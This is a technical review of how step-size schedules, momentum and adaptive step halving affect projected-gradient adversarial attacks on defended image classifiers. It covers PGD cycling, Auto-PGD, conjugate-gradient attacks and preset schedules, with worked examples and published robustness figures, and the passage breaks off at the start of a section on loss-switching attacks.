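# Step-size schedules and momentum in gradient-based adversarial attacks

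## Fixed-step PGD: why the attack can go round in circles

A gradient-based adversarial attack changes an input in small steps, guided by the gradient of a neural network's loss. The loss is a number that rises as the network's answer gets worse, and for an image the gradient gives the effect of each pixel on it. A successful attack produces an adversarial example, an input altered slightly, within a stated limit, so that the network gets it wrong. That limit is the perturbation budget, written ε. In the L∞ norm, it is the most that any single pixel value may change.

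The step-size schedule sets how far the attack moves at each iteration, and momentum lets past gradients or past moves influence the next one. Their effects can depend on the attacker's goal. A white-box attack aims to fool the same model whose gradients it uses, while a transfer attack aims to fool a different model.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes repeated gradient steps and, after each one, projects the result back into the budget. Plain PGD, with one step size from the first iteration to the last, is the baseline for judging other schedules. On an L∞ budget it keeps a perturbation δ, which starts at zero, and repeats a single update:

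δ ← P(δ + α · sign(∇L(x + δ, y)))

Here L is the network's loss on the image x with true label y, ∇L is its gradient with respect to the pixels, α is the step size, and P clips the change in each pixel to the range from −ε to ε. Because the update keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, every pixel moves by the full α at every iteration unless the clipping stops it. A pixel that is almost at its best value moves just as far as one that is far from it. *The Power of Decaying Steps* (2026) describes a sign step as an ordinary gradient ascent step whose effective size grows as the gradient shrinks.

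### How a loop forms

Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, observed that when PGD fails to break an image, its iterates often return to an exact earlier point. Each point depends only on the one before it, so the attack then repeats the same path forever. With a constant step of α = ε/4 and a start at zero, the change in each pixel can take only nine values, from −ε to ε in steps of ε/4. The attack therefore has a finite number of points to visit and must eventually return to one of them.

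The finite number of reachable perturbations does not explain why the repeat comes early. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32×32 colour pictures, has 3,072 pixel values. Each can be perturbed in nine ways, so there are 9³⁰⁷² reachable perturbations, and a thousand iterations would almost never hit the same one twice by chance.

Doldo and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. Suppose the nearest adversarial example lies just outside one face of the box of allowed perturbations. The gradient keeps pointing out through that face, and the projection keeps returning the iterate to it. Along the face, the steps overshoot the best point in one direction and then the other, so the iterate enters a cycle of length two between boundary points on either side of the optimum. They often saw two-point cycles and sometimes saw longer ones. Cycles of length four or more were much more common on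 CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than on ImageNet, whose images are larger. On one defended CIFAR-10 model, one run entered a two-point cycle after 845 iterations and another entered a four-point cycle after 934.

Such a cycle can be seen in the cosine similarity of signed gradients, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and −1 when they are opposite. In a two-point cycle on the same CIFAR-10 model, the similarity between consecutive signed gradients settled near 0.7, while the similarity between those two iterations apart went to 1. For vectors whose entries are all +1 or −1, cosine similarity equals one minus twice the share of entries that differ, so 0.7 means that about 15 percent of the entries change sign at each iteration. The other 85 percent push their pixel values in the same direction every time, which is possible in a closed loop only if those values are already at the limit.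 Most pixel values therefore stay at ±ε while some 460 move back and forth by one step.

Doldo and colleagues found no cycles in the interior of the box. They suspect this is because nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional box lies close to its boundary. A perturbation counts as being on the boundary if even one pixel is at its limit, so the pixels that keep flipping may still be anywhere in their range.

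### Stopping at the first repeat

The 2025 paper proposes stopping the attack as soon as it returns to an earlier perturbation. After each update, the algorithm checks whether the model's output is now wrong. If it is, the attack has succeeded. If not, the algorithm looks for the new perturbation in a stored set of earlier ones. If it finds a match, it stops and returns the verdict "robust". Otherwise, it adds the perturbation to the set and continues the attack until the budget runs out. To save memory, the implementation stores only a hash of each perturbation, a short value computed from the perturbation's values.

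Stopping the attack once it returns to an earlier point loses nothing, because it would only repeat points that have already failed to fool the model. This holds only if the step size is constant and the model is deterministic, so it doesn't apply to a defence that adds fresh random noise at every evaluation.

Doldo and colleagues tested the method on twelve defended models from RobustBench, a public collection of networks trained to resist attacks. They allowed 1,000 iterations per image, with steps of ε/4, and set ε to 8/255 on the CIFAR sets and 4/255 on ImageNet. Robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under attack, was identical with and without cycle detection on all twelve. The savings varied a great deal:

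| Dataset | Reduction in iterations, by model |
|---|---|
| ImageNet | 92%, 91%, 91%, 90%, 42% |
| CIFAR-10 | 96%, 95%, 46% |
| CIFAR-100 | 96%, 96%, under 2%, under 2% |

In the best case, a small network on CIFAR-10, the total number of iterations fell from 5.97 million to 216,000. On the two CIFAR-100 models with almost no saving, the median image that survived the attack used all 1,000 iterations without a revisit. Cycling is therefore common but not universal, and the experiments do not explain why those two models differ. Where no cycles occurred, checking for them increased running time by at most 2 percent.

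Doldo and colleagues also tried a version of the attack that jumps to a new random start whenever a loop closes, with 500 iterations in all, on the seven CIFAR models. Robust accuracy fell by at most 0.34 percentage points, and on two models it did not fall at all. So the loops mainly waste computation rather than weaken the attack, at least compared with taking more fixed steps of the same size from a new start. Smaller steps might still find adversarial examples that these miss. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) had already introduced an attack that halves its step size, partly to avoid getting stuck in cycles.

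### A worked example in one dimension

Overshoot can occur even with a single variable, for example when maximising f(x) = −(x − 0.3)² on the interval [−1, 1] with sign steps from x = 0. The peak is at 0.3, well inside the interval, so the projection has no effect. The gradient is positive below 0.3 and negative above it.

The constant schedule uses steps of 0.25 throughout. The cosine-annealed schedule lowers the step along half a cosine wave over eight iterations, with α = 0.125 · (1 + cos(πt/8)) for t = 0 to 7, so that the step falls from 0.25 to about 0.01. The momentum runs go back to constant steps of 0.25 but follow the sign of an accumulated gradient g, which starts at zero:

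g ← μ · g + sign(f′(x)), then x ← x + 0.25 · sign(g)

with sign(0) taken as 0. The decay factor μ is the weight on the accumulated gradient at each iteration: 0 means no memory and 1 means no forgetting. Adding only the sign of each new gradient matches MI-FGSM, the momentum attack of a later section, which divides every gradient by its L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its entries, before adding it. In one dimension that division leaves just the sign.

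| Iteration | Constant step | Cosine-annealed | Momentum, μ = 1 | Momentum, μ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.250 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.490 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.277 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.450 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.325 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.248 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.25 | 0.284 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.294 | 0 | 0.50 |

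The constant-step run alternates between 0.25 and 0.5 forever, so it never gets closer than 0.05 to the peak at 0.3. The annealed run also overshoots, crossing the peak four times, but its overshoots shrink with the step size, and it ends about 0.006 from the peak.

A gauge from *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2021) puts numbers on the difference. The first-order stationary condition, or FOSC, is the largest gain that a straight-line approximation of the loss predicts anywhere in the allowed set:

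FOSC(x) = max over allowed x′ of ⟨x′ − x, ∇f(x)⟩

FOSC is zero at a flat point, and also at a boundary point where the gradient pushes straight out of the set. In the constant-step run it alternates between 0.075 and 0.6, while in the annealed run it ends below 0.009. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) connects FOSC with the cosine similarities above. It argues, in one dimension, that if the steps together are long enough to cross the budget and FOSC is still above zero at the end, successive gradients cannot all have agreed in direction, because gradients that agreed would have taken the iterate to the boundary and kept it there.

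An attack needs to find only one point where the model errs, which need not be the exact peak. If the model erred everywhere between 0.2 and 0.4, all four runs would succeed at the first iteration. If it erred only between 0.28 and 0.32, only the annealed run would succeed, at the seventh iteration.

### Momentum does not rule cycles out

Doldo and colleagues remark that methods such as momentum could prevent these cycles, but momentum with μ = 1 does not do so in this example. The run overshoots further than without momentum, because the accumulated gradient must cancel before the direction can change. After eight iterations both x and g are back at zero, and the run repeats. It swings between 0 and 0.75, three times the width of the original cycle, and never comes closer to the peak than plain PGD did.

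With μ = 0.5, momentum has no effect. The weights on past gradients are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, which always add up to less than 1, so past gradients can never outweigh the current sign. The same is true for any smaller decay factor. With μ = 0.9, x follows a third pattern, repeating the cycle 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25.

Momentum invalidates the proof behind cycle detection, because returning to an earlier perturbation no longer determines the points that follow. In the run with μ = 1, x is 0.25 at iteration 1 on the way up and again at iteration 6 on the way down, but the next points differ. A detector would therefore have to compare the accumulated gradient as well as the perturbation.

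Nor is the trouble peculiar to sign steps. The heavy-ball method, the classical form of momentum, uses true gradients and adds a fraction β of the last move to each new one. For minimisation its update is

x_{t+1} = x_t − γ∇f(x_t) + β(x_t − x_{t−1})

*Analysis and Design of Optimization Algorithms via Integral Quadratic Constraints* (2014) gives a function of one variable on which this method, with textbook settings, falls into a cycle of three points. The cycle is attracting, so runs that start near it converge to it. This happens even though the function is smooth and strongly convex, with a single minimum and curvature that stays between two positive bounds.

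Goujaud, Taylor and Dieuleveut (2023), in *Provable non-accelerations of the heavy-ball method*, then showed that retuning does not fully solve the problem. For every choice of γ and β, either the method loses its speed advantage on quadratic functions, or it fails to converge on some smooth, strongly convex function. They proved this using functions of two variables on which the method cycles. Fotopoulos, Helcig and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Acceleration of the Heavy-Ball Method in 1D*, extended the result to functions of one variable by rotating the two-dimensional cycles and projecting them onto a line.

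Adam, a popular optimiser that combines momentum with a step rescaled by the size of recent gradients, behaves similarly. Bock and Weiß (2022), in *Non-Convergence and Limit Cycles in the Adam optimizer*, proved that two-point cycles exist on quadratic functions for every choice of its hyperparameters. Fong and Yang (2026), in *Adam at the Edge of Stability*, give an exact cycle of this type, with momentum switched on, in which the gradient reverses at every step. *A general system of differential equations to model first order adaptive algorithms* (2018) concludes that Adam's learning rate must decay for the oscillations to die out. These methods show that using past gradients does not guarantee that an optimiser will avoid cycling, although none of them is identical to a momentum attack on an image.

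A one-dimensional example cannot show some pixels stuck at their limits while others oscillate, or a pixel whose gradient changes sign because another pixel has moved, which is one way longer cycles could arise. The loss in this example also has only one peak. On a loss with several peaks, the momentum run's wide swing could be an advantage. If the model erred only near x = 0.75, the momentum run would reach that error at its third iteration, while the constant-step and annealed runs would both miss it. Because the example uses only one function, it also cannot show whether a perturbation would fool a second model.

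### A convergence proof, and what it leaves out

Deng, He and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries*, proved that PGD with a constant step gets close to a local maximum of the loss in a modest number of iterations. Their version of PGD moves along the gradient itself instead of its sign, and it keeps the perturbation within an L2 ball, which limits its overall length.

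Using the true gradient instead of its sign makes a large difference. In the one-dimensional example, a step of 0.25 · f′(x) halves the distance to the peak at every iteration, and x reaches 0.2988 after eight iterations. The multiplier stays constant, but the moves shrink because the gradient does. With a multiplier of 1, x would alternate between 0 and 0.6, so even true gradients need a small enough step.

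The theorem covers a network with one hidden layer, smooth activations, random untrained weights, a single output and a squared-error loss. The attack starts from a random point inside the ball, and the network's prediction error must stay away from zero throughout the ball. For d inputs, the hidden layer's width m must be at least of order d^(5/2). The budget ε must be below order 1/(log m)², and the step η must be below both that order and ε². Under these conditions, with high probability, PGD takes on the order of 1/η² iterations to reach a point on the surface of the ball within order √η of a local maximum.

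Even in this case, a constant step only brings the iterate into a neighbourhood of the maximum. Deng and colleagues get convergence to the maximum itself by shrinking the step to zero once the iterate is near, but slowly enough that the step sizes still sum to infinity. If the step shrinks in proportion to 1/s, where s is the number of iterations since the shrinking began, the squared distance to the maximum falls at the same rate.

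The proof does not cover sign steps or L∞ budgets, so it does not apply to the attack that Doldo and colleagues studied. It also does not cover deep networks or, most importantly, trained ones, whereas the loops reported in 2025 appeared on models that had undergone extensive defensive training. Deng and colleagues limit their conclusion to the initial phase of adversarial training and warn that cycles may occur later. In their experiments with a convolutional network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, PGD took far longer to leave a bad starting region after many epochs of adversarial training than at the beginning.

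### When a constant step is enough

Convergence hardly matters on undefended models. Doldo and colleagues attacked a standard ResNet-50, an image classifier with no defence, on ImageNet with ε = 4/255 and steps of ε/4, and the attack took a median of three iterations to cause a misclassification. Three such steps can move a pixel at most three quarters of the way to its limit, so the attack succeeded on at least half of the images before the limit could affect it.

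The pattern is similar on defended models when the attack succeeds. The median number of iterations was two or three on all twelve models, and the mean was below eight. A schedule can make a difference only for images that survive the first few steps even though an adversarial example exists within the budget. Judging by RobustBench's evaluations, which use several attacks and need more computation, ImageNet has few such images. The fixed-step estimates of robust accuracy were within one percentage point of RobustBench's on all but one of the ImageNet models. The gap was up to three points on CIFAR-10 and up to seven on CIFAR-100.

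## Auto-PGD: shrinking the step when progress stalls

RobustBench's reference figures come from AutoAttack, a sequence of four attacks. Two of them are versions of Auto-PGD (APGD), which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020. Auto-PGD uses the same budget and sign steps as ordinary PGD, but it starts with a very large step size and halves it when too few steps increase the loss. The user chooses only the number of iterations.

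Auto-PGD was designed to stop evaluations from depending on a guessed step size. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019) had already noted that the right schedule varies with the optimiser, the model and the dataset. Step sizes are still sometimes chosen badly. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), a ten-step PGD attack on tabular data was weaker than the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one sign step of the full budget. PGD became steadily stronger as the step size was raised from 0.005 towards 0.10, and it overtook FGSM at 0.05 and above.

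### The update and its light momentum

Each iteration of Auto-PGD first takes an ordinary projected sign step to a trial point z. It then mixes that move with the previous one:

z = P(x_k + η · sign(∇L(x_k)))

x_{k+1} = P(x_k + 0.75 · (z − x_k) + 0.25 · (x_k − x_{k−1}))

Here x_k is the perturbed image after k updates, η is the step size, and P is the projection as before. Croce and Hein use α for the weight of 0.75, not for the step size. The first update is a plain sign step because there is no earlier move to include.

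The starting step is 2ε, the full width of a pixel's allowed range. A sign step of that size moves every pixel with a nonzero gradient to one of its two limits, so z lies at a corner of the box. The momentum formula stops the iterate short of that corner. For example, a pixel that has stayed at +ε and whose gradient turns negative moves to −ε/2 instead of −ε.

The momentum is light because only a quarter of the last displacement carries over. A move's direct influence falls to a sixteenth after two iterations and below 2 percent after three. If the gradient reverses after a run of full steps, the next move is −0.75η + 0.25η = −0.5η, so the pixel reverses direction immediately, unlike in the one-dimensional run with μ = 1. Auto-PGD measures the displacement after projection, so a pixel held at its limit builds up no momentum.

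Light momentum does not remove cycles by itself. With a constant step of 0.25 in the one-dimensional example, this update ends up cycling through roughly 0.29, 0.51, 0.38 and 0.16. It comes within about 0.011 of the peak, closer than plain PGD's 0.05, but it never converges, so the attack also needs a way to shrink the step.

### When the step halves

Auto-PGD reviews its progress at a few checkpoints. It halves the step if either of these conditions holds:

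1. The loss rose in fewer than 75 percent of the updates since the last checkpoint.
2. The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

The one-dimensional loop and a two-point loop both meet the first condition, because the objective rises in only half of their updates. A longer loop could avoid the first condition if the objective rose for three updates and fell on the fourth, but it would then meet the second, because repeating old points cannot produce a new best value.

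After halving the step size, the attack returns to the point with the highest loss so far and continues from there. Smaller steps cover a smaller neighbourhood, so it makes sense to search around the best point. If neither condition holds, the attack continues from its current point with the same step size.

The checkpoints are fixed fractions p_j of the total number of iterations, rounded up. They start from p₀ = 0 and p₁ = 0.22 and follow the rule

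p_{j+1} = p_j + max(p_j − p_{j−1} − 0.03, 0.06)

The gaps therefore shrink by 3 percent of the run each time, until they reach a minimum of 6 percent. For 100 iterations this gives:

| Checkpoint | Updates since the last one | Rises needed to pass condition 1 | Smallest possible step afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 22 | 17 | ε |
| 41 | 19 | 15 | ε/2 |
| 57 | 16 | 12 | ε/4 |
| 70 | 13 | 10 | ε/8 |
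| 80 | 10 | 8 | ε/16 |
| 87 | 7 | 6 | ε/32 |
| 93 | 6 | 5 | ε/64 |
| 99 | 6 | 5 | no updates left |

In the published algorithm, the check at iteration 99 comes after the last update, so at most seven halvings can affect the search. The checkpoints are fixed in advance, but whether the step is halved at each one depends on the image, so two images under the same attack can end with very different step sizes.

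### Why a larger budget starts more slowly

The checkpoints are set as fractions of the run, so a longer run takes more iterations at the full step of 2ε. The first halving can come at iteration 6 in a 25-iteration run, but no earlier than iteration 220 in a 1,000-iteration run.

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with constant-step PGD on defended MNIST and CIFAR-10 models, using 1,000 test images. They gave Auto-PGD six budgets between 25 and 1,000 iterations. They ran PGD with the same momentum for 1,000 iterations at seven constant step sizes, from 2ε down to ε/100. With a larger budget, Auto-PGD's loss rose more slowly at first but ended higher. They attribute this to the longer exploration phase, which gives up small early gains to find a better region to refine.

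The constant-step runs mostly levelled off early at all step sizes, and extra iterations after that added little. Auto-PGD reached a higher loss than these runs at every iteration budget, and nearly always a lower robust accuracy. The number of iterations is therefore a poor measure of how thorough a constant-step attack is.

### Auto-PGD against six fixed-step attacks

The larger comparison covered 43 models defended against L∞ attacks. Croce and Hein tested PGD with and without momentum at fixed step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε. They ran each of these six attacks and Auto-PGD for 100 iterations with five restarts.

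They repeated the comparison with three losses. Cross-entropy is the usual training loss, and it rises as the model's probability for the correct class falls. The CW loss, named after Carlini and Wagner, is the highest wrong-class score minus the correct-class score. The difference of logits ratio, or DLR, divides that difference by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't change it.

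| Loss | Models on which Auto-PGD did best | Mean robust accuracy, Auto-PGD | Mean, momentum with ε/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 32 of 43 | 54.00% | 54.84% |
| CW | 37 of 43 | 49.46% | 50.42% |
| DLR | 35 of 43 | 48.53% | 50.47% |

This test is demanding because it compares Auto-PGD with the best of the six attacks on each model, while an evaluator who fixes one step size in advance cannot pick the best one for each model. Two of the 32 cross-entropy results are ties. The fixed-step column shows the setting that most often gave the lowest value.

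Under cross-entropy, Auto-PGD's median gain over momentum PGD with a fixed step size of ε/4 was only 0.25 percentage points, but a few models raised the mean gain to 0.84. On one of them, robust accuracy was 13.33 percent under the fixed-step attack and 4.48 percent under Auto-PGD. The main benefit of Auto-PGD is therefore that it protects against occasionally overestimating a model's robustness by a wide margin.

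### Where Auto-PGD loses

Under cross-entropy, Auto-PGD lost on 11 models. On five of them, it lost by less than 0.1 points. On the other six, it lost by 2.2 to 6.8 points, and the best attack on all six was plain PGD with a constant step of 2ε. On most other models, that step was clearly worse than the smaller ones.

Croce and Hein attribute these failures to gradient masking. If a defence makes the loss surface too irregular for gradients to guide small steps, jumping across the whole box can work better. They describe PGD with such a large step as an informed random search. Auto-PGD starts with the same step size but adds momentum and later reduces the step, and both changes could interfere with a random search.

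Croce and Hein's per-model results let us separate these two effects. The table compares two CIFAR-10 models: Carmon2019, which has no obvious masking, and feature scattering, a defence on which Auto-PGD lost by a wide margin. They report the means for Auto-PGD and for momentum with ε/4, and the other means follow from their per-model figures. All values are robust accuracy under cross-entropy.

| Attack | Mean of 43 models | Carmon2019 | Feature scattering |
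|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, ε/4 | 55.02% | 61.86% | 66.79% |
| Momentum, ε/4 | 54.84% | 61.79% | 66.50% |
| Plain, 2ε | 55.12% | 63.15% | 57.31% |
| Momentum, 2ε | 54.70% | 61.84% | 61.15% |
| Auto-PGD | 54.00% | 61.47% | 62.03% |

On feature scattering, adding momentum to the constant 2ε attack raised robust accuracy by 3.84 points, and halving the step and returning to the best point added another 0.88. On all five CIFAR-10 defences where Auto-PGD lost by more than two points, momentum accounts for 1.9 to 6.7 points of the gap and the rest of the algorithm for less than one. Momentum probably hurts because it keeps pixels from jumping all the way to the opposite limit, so the search covers fewer corners of the box. The sixth model, an MNIST defence, does not fit this explanation, because all six fixed-step attacks beat Auto-PGD there by more than three points.

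### What each part contributes

Momentum has little effect when the step is moderate. With a step of ε/4, it lowered mean robust accuracy by 0.18 points. It helped more on MNIST, where Croce and Hein found that PGD reached a much lower loss without it. With a step of 2ε, the effect of momentum is larger and depends on the model. It lowered robust accuracy by 1.31 points on Carmon2019 but weakened the attack on models with masked gradients.

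The attacks in the last two rows of the table both start at 2ε with the same momentum, so they differ only in the adaptive part of the algorithm. Halving the step and returning to the best point together lowered the mean by 0.70 points. The experiments do not include halving without the return, so they cannot show how much each contributes. They also do not compare the two conditions with a schedule that halves the step at every checkpoint regardless of progress.

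The choice of loss matters much more than either. Auto-PGD's mean fell by 5.47 points when Croce and Hein replaced cross-entropy with DLR. Some individual results changed far more. On one CIFAR-10 defence, robust accuracy under Auto-PGD was 85.58 percent with cross-entropy and below 1 percent with either of the other losses.

Cross-entropy can fail because of rounding. When a model is almost certain of the correct class, the gradient can be so small that the computer rounds it to zero. Its sign is then also zero, so no step size will move the pixel. On another CIFAR-10 defence, all six fixed-step attacks and Auto-PGD gave the same robust accuracy with cross-entropy, 78.94 percent. With the CW loss, Auto-PGD lowered it to about 40 percent. Croce and Hein showed that dividing that model's scores by a constant, which leaves its decisions unchanged, made plain PGD far more effective.

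The sign step may also limit Auto-PGD. *Rethinking PGD Attack* (2023) found that steps along the raw gradient were stronger in the first few iterations, while sign steps did well later. Its hybrid attack therefore replaces the first two of Auto-PGD's 100 updates with raw-gradient steps. The step size for those two updates needs careful tuning, the kind Auto-PGD was meant to remove.

### A conflicting comparison from 2025

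Doldo and colleagues challenged the claim that an adaptive schedule makes a stronger attack. They compared Auto-PGD with PGD using a fixed step of ε/4 on seven CIFAR models, with cross-entropy loss and ε = 8/255. Auto-PGD had five restarts, for a total of 500 iterations on each surviving image. Fixed-step PGD with cycle detection was limited to 500 iterations, as was the version that restarts from a new point after each cycle.

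| Model | Auto-PGD | Fixed step | Fixed step with jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving_edm, CIFAR-100 | 56.48% | 45.02% | 45.03% |
| XCiT-L12, CIFAR-100 | 38.46% | 38.93% | 38.68% |
| WRN-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 48.41% | 48.19% | 47.85% |
| Improving_trades, CIFAR-100 | 51.01% | 40.30% | 40.33% |
| Carmon2019, CIFAR-10 | 69.35% | 62.02% | 61.92% |
| XCiT-L12, CIFAR-10 | 70.09% | 59.05% | 58.78% |
| R18_ddpm, CIFAR-10 | 58.38% | 59.61% | 59.34% |

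The fixed-step attack was stronger on five models, by more than seven points on four of them. Auto-PGD was stronger on the other two, by 0.47 and 1.23 points. Doldo and colleagues recommend running the faster fixed-step attack first, then using slower attacks only on the images the model still classifies correctly.

They also argue that the 2020 comparison was unfair to PGD because PGD restarted only after 100 iterations, even if a run had started cycling long before. The objection is reasonable, but the jumps had little effect in their own results, which suggests that it changes little.

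Carmon2019 appears in both comparisons. Its fixed-step results agree closely, at 61.86 percent in 2020 and 62.02 percent in 2025, but its Auto-PGD results differ. Croce and Hein reported 61.47 percent with five restarts and 61.74 percent with a single run of 100 iterations. The 2025 figure is 69.35 percent, even though that attack used 500 iterations.

*Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (Yamamura, Sato and colleagues, 2022) reports a third measurement, a 39.59 percent success rate for Auto-PGD on this model with the CW loss and five restarts. That rate appears to include images the model misclassified before the attack, which would leave 60.41 percent correctly classified after it. Croce and Hein had found 60.48 percent with the same loss.

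On Carmon2019, the two comparisons therefore conflict in their Auto-PGD results but not in their fixed-step results. The 2025 Auto-PGD figure is the outlier. Doldo and colleagues used AutoAttack's own code, so the cause is unclear, but a problem with the settings or with how they ran the attack seems more likely than a real weakness of eight points. If the 2020 figure is right, Auto-PGD beats even the version with jumps on this model, by 0.45 points.

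The other three large gaps, of about 11 points each, need the same caution until someone reproduces them. On the three remaining models, the attacks differ by at most 1.23 points, and Auto-PGD does better on two. This is close to the 2020 results, where a well-chosen constant step came within a fraction of a point of Auto-PGD on most models.

### The same schedule with a different direction

Yamamura and colleagues kept Auto-PGD's starting step, checkpoints and halving conditions, and changed the direction of the steps. Their Auto Conjugate Gradient attack, or ACG, borrows from the conjugate gradient method, a classical technique for solving linear equations and minimising functions. The direction s combines the new gradient with the previous direction:

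s_k = ∇L(x_k) + β_k · s_{k−1}, then x_{k+1} = P(x_k + η · sign(s_k))

This looks like momentum with a decay factor β, but the attack recalculates β at every iteration from the change in the gradient. With y = ∇L(x_{k−1}) − ∇L(x_k), the formula is

β_k = −⟨∇L(x_k), y⟩ / ⟨s_{k−1}, y⟩

β can be negative, in which case the attack subtracts the previous direction. ACG sets β to zero if its denominator is zero.

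The experiments covered 64 RobustBench models, with the CW loss, 100 iterations and five restarts. ACG had a higher success rate than Auto-PGD on 63 of them. The gain was between 0.14 and 1.18 points on 62 models and 6.10 points on the other, a CIFAR-10 model. On the one model where Auto-PGD did better, the difference was 0.21 points. A single ACG run matched or beat five Auto-PGD runs on about three quarters of the models, with nearly the same computation per iteration.

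This result depends on negative values of β. When Yamamura and colleagues replaced them with zero on three models, ACG fell slightly behind Auto-PGD on two, and its gain on the third shrank from 6.10 points to 1.01. In these runs, β was zero in 30 to 41 percent of iterations. Much of ACG's benefit therefore comes from steps that go against the previous direction, rather than from more weight on past gradients.

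Such steps help the attack move around. Auto-PGD's points tend to lie close to the boundary of the box, and its gradient steps point outwards, so the projection cancels much of each move. ACG moved further between iterations. The wrong class with the highest score also changed at least once during ACG's run on 42.47 percent of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 1.36 percent for Auto-PGD. On 96 percent of the images where ACG succeeded and Auto-PGD failed, the two attacks ended with different wrong classes scoring highest.

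Yamamura and colleagues defined a diversity index to measure how widely an attack searches. The index is low when the attack's last ten points form tight clusters. Auto-PGD's index fell gradually over 100 iterations, which supports Croce and Hein's claim that the schedule moves from exploring to refining. But it was lower than ACG's even at the start, when Auto-PGD's steps are largest, so large steps alone did not produce a wide search.

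A further experiment located the stage at which the direction matters. On the model with the 6.10-point gain, the attack switched between the two directions when the step size reached a given value:

| Directions used | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Auto-PGD throughout | 49.67% |
| Gradient at 2ε, conjugate gradient from ε on | 50.85% |
| Conjugate gradient at 2ε, gradient from ε on | 55.77% |
| ACG throughout | 55.77% |

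Using the conjugate direction only until the first halving gave the full benefit. Switching to the conjugate direction after the step had shrunk to ε recovered little of the gain. On this model, the early search determines which region the smaller steps refine, and the schedule cannot make up for a poor region later. The effect is probably weaker on other models, because the attacks differed by far the most on this one.

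### Auto-PGD in robustness evaluation in 2026

Auto-PGD is mainly used as part of AutoAttack. The standard version runs Auto-PGD once with cross-entropy and then with a targeted form of DLR, which aims at each of nine wrong classes in turn. It also runs FAB, an attack that looks for the smallest successful perturbation, and Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail.

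In the original tests on 49 models, Croce and Hein obtained lower robust accuracy than the defences' designers had reported on all but one, and by more than 10 points on 13. Of the two versions of Auto-PGD, the one using cross-entropy gave lower accuracy than reported for 21 models, and the one using targeted DLR did so for 45.

Square Attack uses no gradients, so it can succeed where gradients are uninformative, a problem no step-size schedule can fix. One CIFAR-10 defence made the classifier's output discontinuous, so its gradients gave little information about nearby points. Against this defence, Auto-PGD left robust accuracy at 39.99 percent with cross-entropy and 32.34 percent with targeted DLR. Square Attack lowered it to 20.44 percent, and to 8.0 percent on a smaller sample when Croce and Hein allowed more attempts.

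AutoAttack is still the usual test for deterministic CIFAR classifiers, according to Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*. Their defence starts each run from a random internal state, so they used AutoAttack's version for randomised models and averaged over 20 random samples. They reported a robust accuracy of 76.63 percent on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. To check for gradient masking, they also ran PGD with 10 to 100 steps, Square Attack, and a transfer attack computed on a ResNet-50.

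## Cosine annealing and step drops under a fixed budget

Auto-PGD watches the loss to decide when to shrink its step. A simpler option is to fix the whole schedule before the attack starts, as is common for the learning rate in network training. Two shapes are common. Step drops keep the step constant for a while and then divide it, usually by ten, at chosen iterations. Cosine annealing lowers it smoothly from a maximum α_max to a minimum α_min over T iterations:

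α_t = α_min + ½ · (α_max − α_min) · (1 + cos(πt/T))

The cosine curve is flat at both ends, so the attack spends many iterations near its largest step size and many near its smallest. With either cosine annealing or step drops, every image gets the same sequence of step sizes, whether or not its loss is still rising.

### Step drops and the choice of optimiser

In *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, Gowal, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind describe how they tuned PGD over a year of testing on four image datasets. They found the usual settings (a sign step, cross-entropy loss and a constant step size of about ε/10) suboptimal on every dataset and model they tried.

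Their own starting point replaced all three with the Adam optimiser, the CW loss and a step of 0.1, which they cut to 0.01 halfway through the run and to 0.001 after three quarters of it. For pixel values between 0 and 1 and a budget of ε = 8/255, a step of 0.1 is larger than the whole range a pixel may cover. The attack therefore begins with jumps across that range and ends with steps of about ε/31.

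Gowal and colleagues found that Adam gave the most consistent results and depended less on the step size than sign steps did. This may be because Adam rescales the step for each pixel separately. Its first step is nearly the same size for all pixels, like a sign step. If a pixel's gradient then keeps changing sign, its running average mostly cancels out and that pixel slows down, while pixels with steady gradients keep moving at full speed. Sign steps were more efficient in some cases, such as on networks with sigmoid activations, which flatten out for large inputs and leave very small gradients. Gowal and colleagues also list momentum as an option but report no results for it.

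These findings are statements of experience, without a table that changes only the optimiser or only the schedule. The closest evidence compares tuned PGD with results on public leaderboards, using the same number of gradient steps:

| Defended model | Leaderboard attack | Tuned PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Madry, MNIST | 89.62% | 89.03% |
| Madry, CIFAR-10 | 45.21% | 45.18% |
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 56.53% | 54.05% |

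Tuning changed robust accuracy very little on one model and by 2.48 points on another. On the TRADES model, however, the leaderboard attack was a single run of 1,000 steps, while the tuned attack used 20 runs of 50 steps, so restarts could account for much of that difference.

### Two attacks that change the loss as well as the step

GAMA-PGD and the Margin Decomposition (MD) attack, both from 2020, use a preset schedule and change the loss during the run. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos, 2022) describes both and tests them for 100 iterations.

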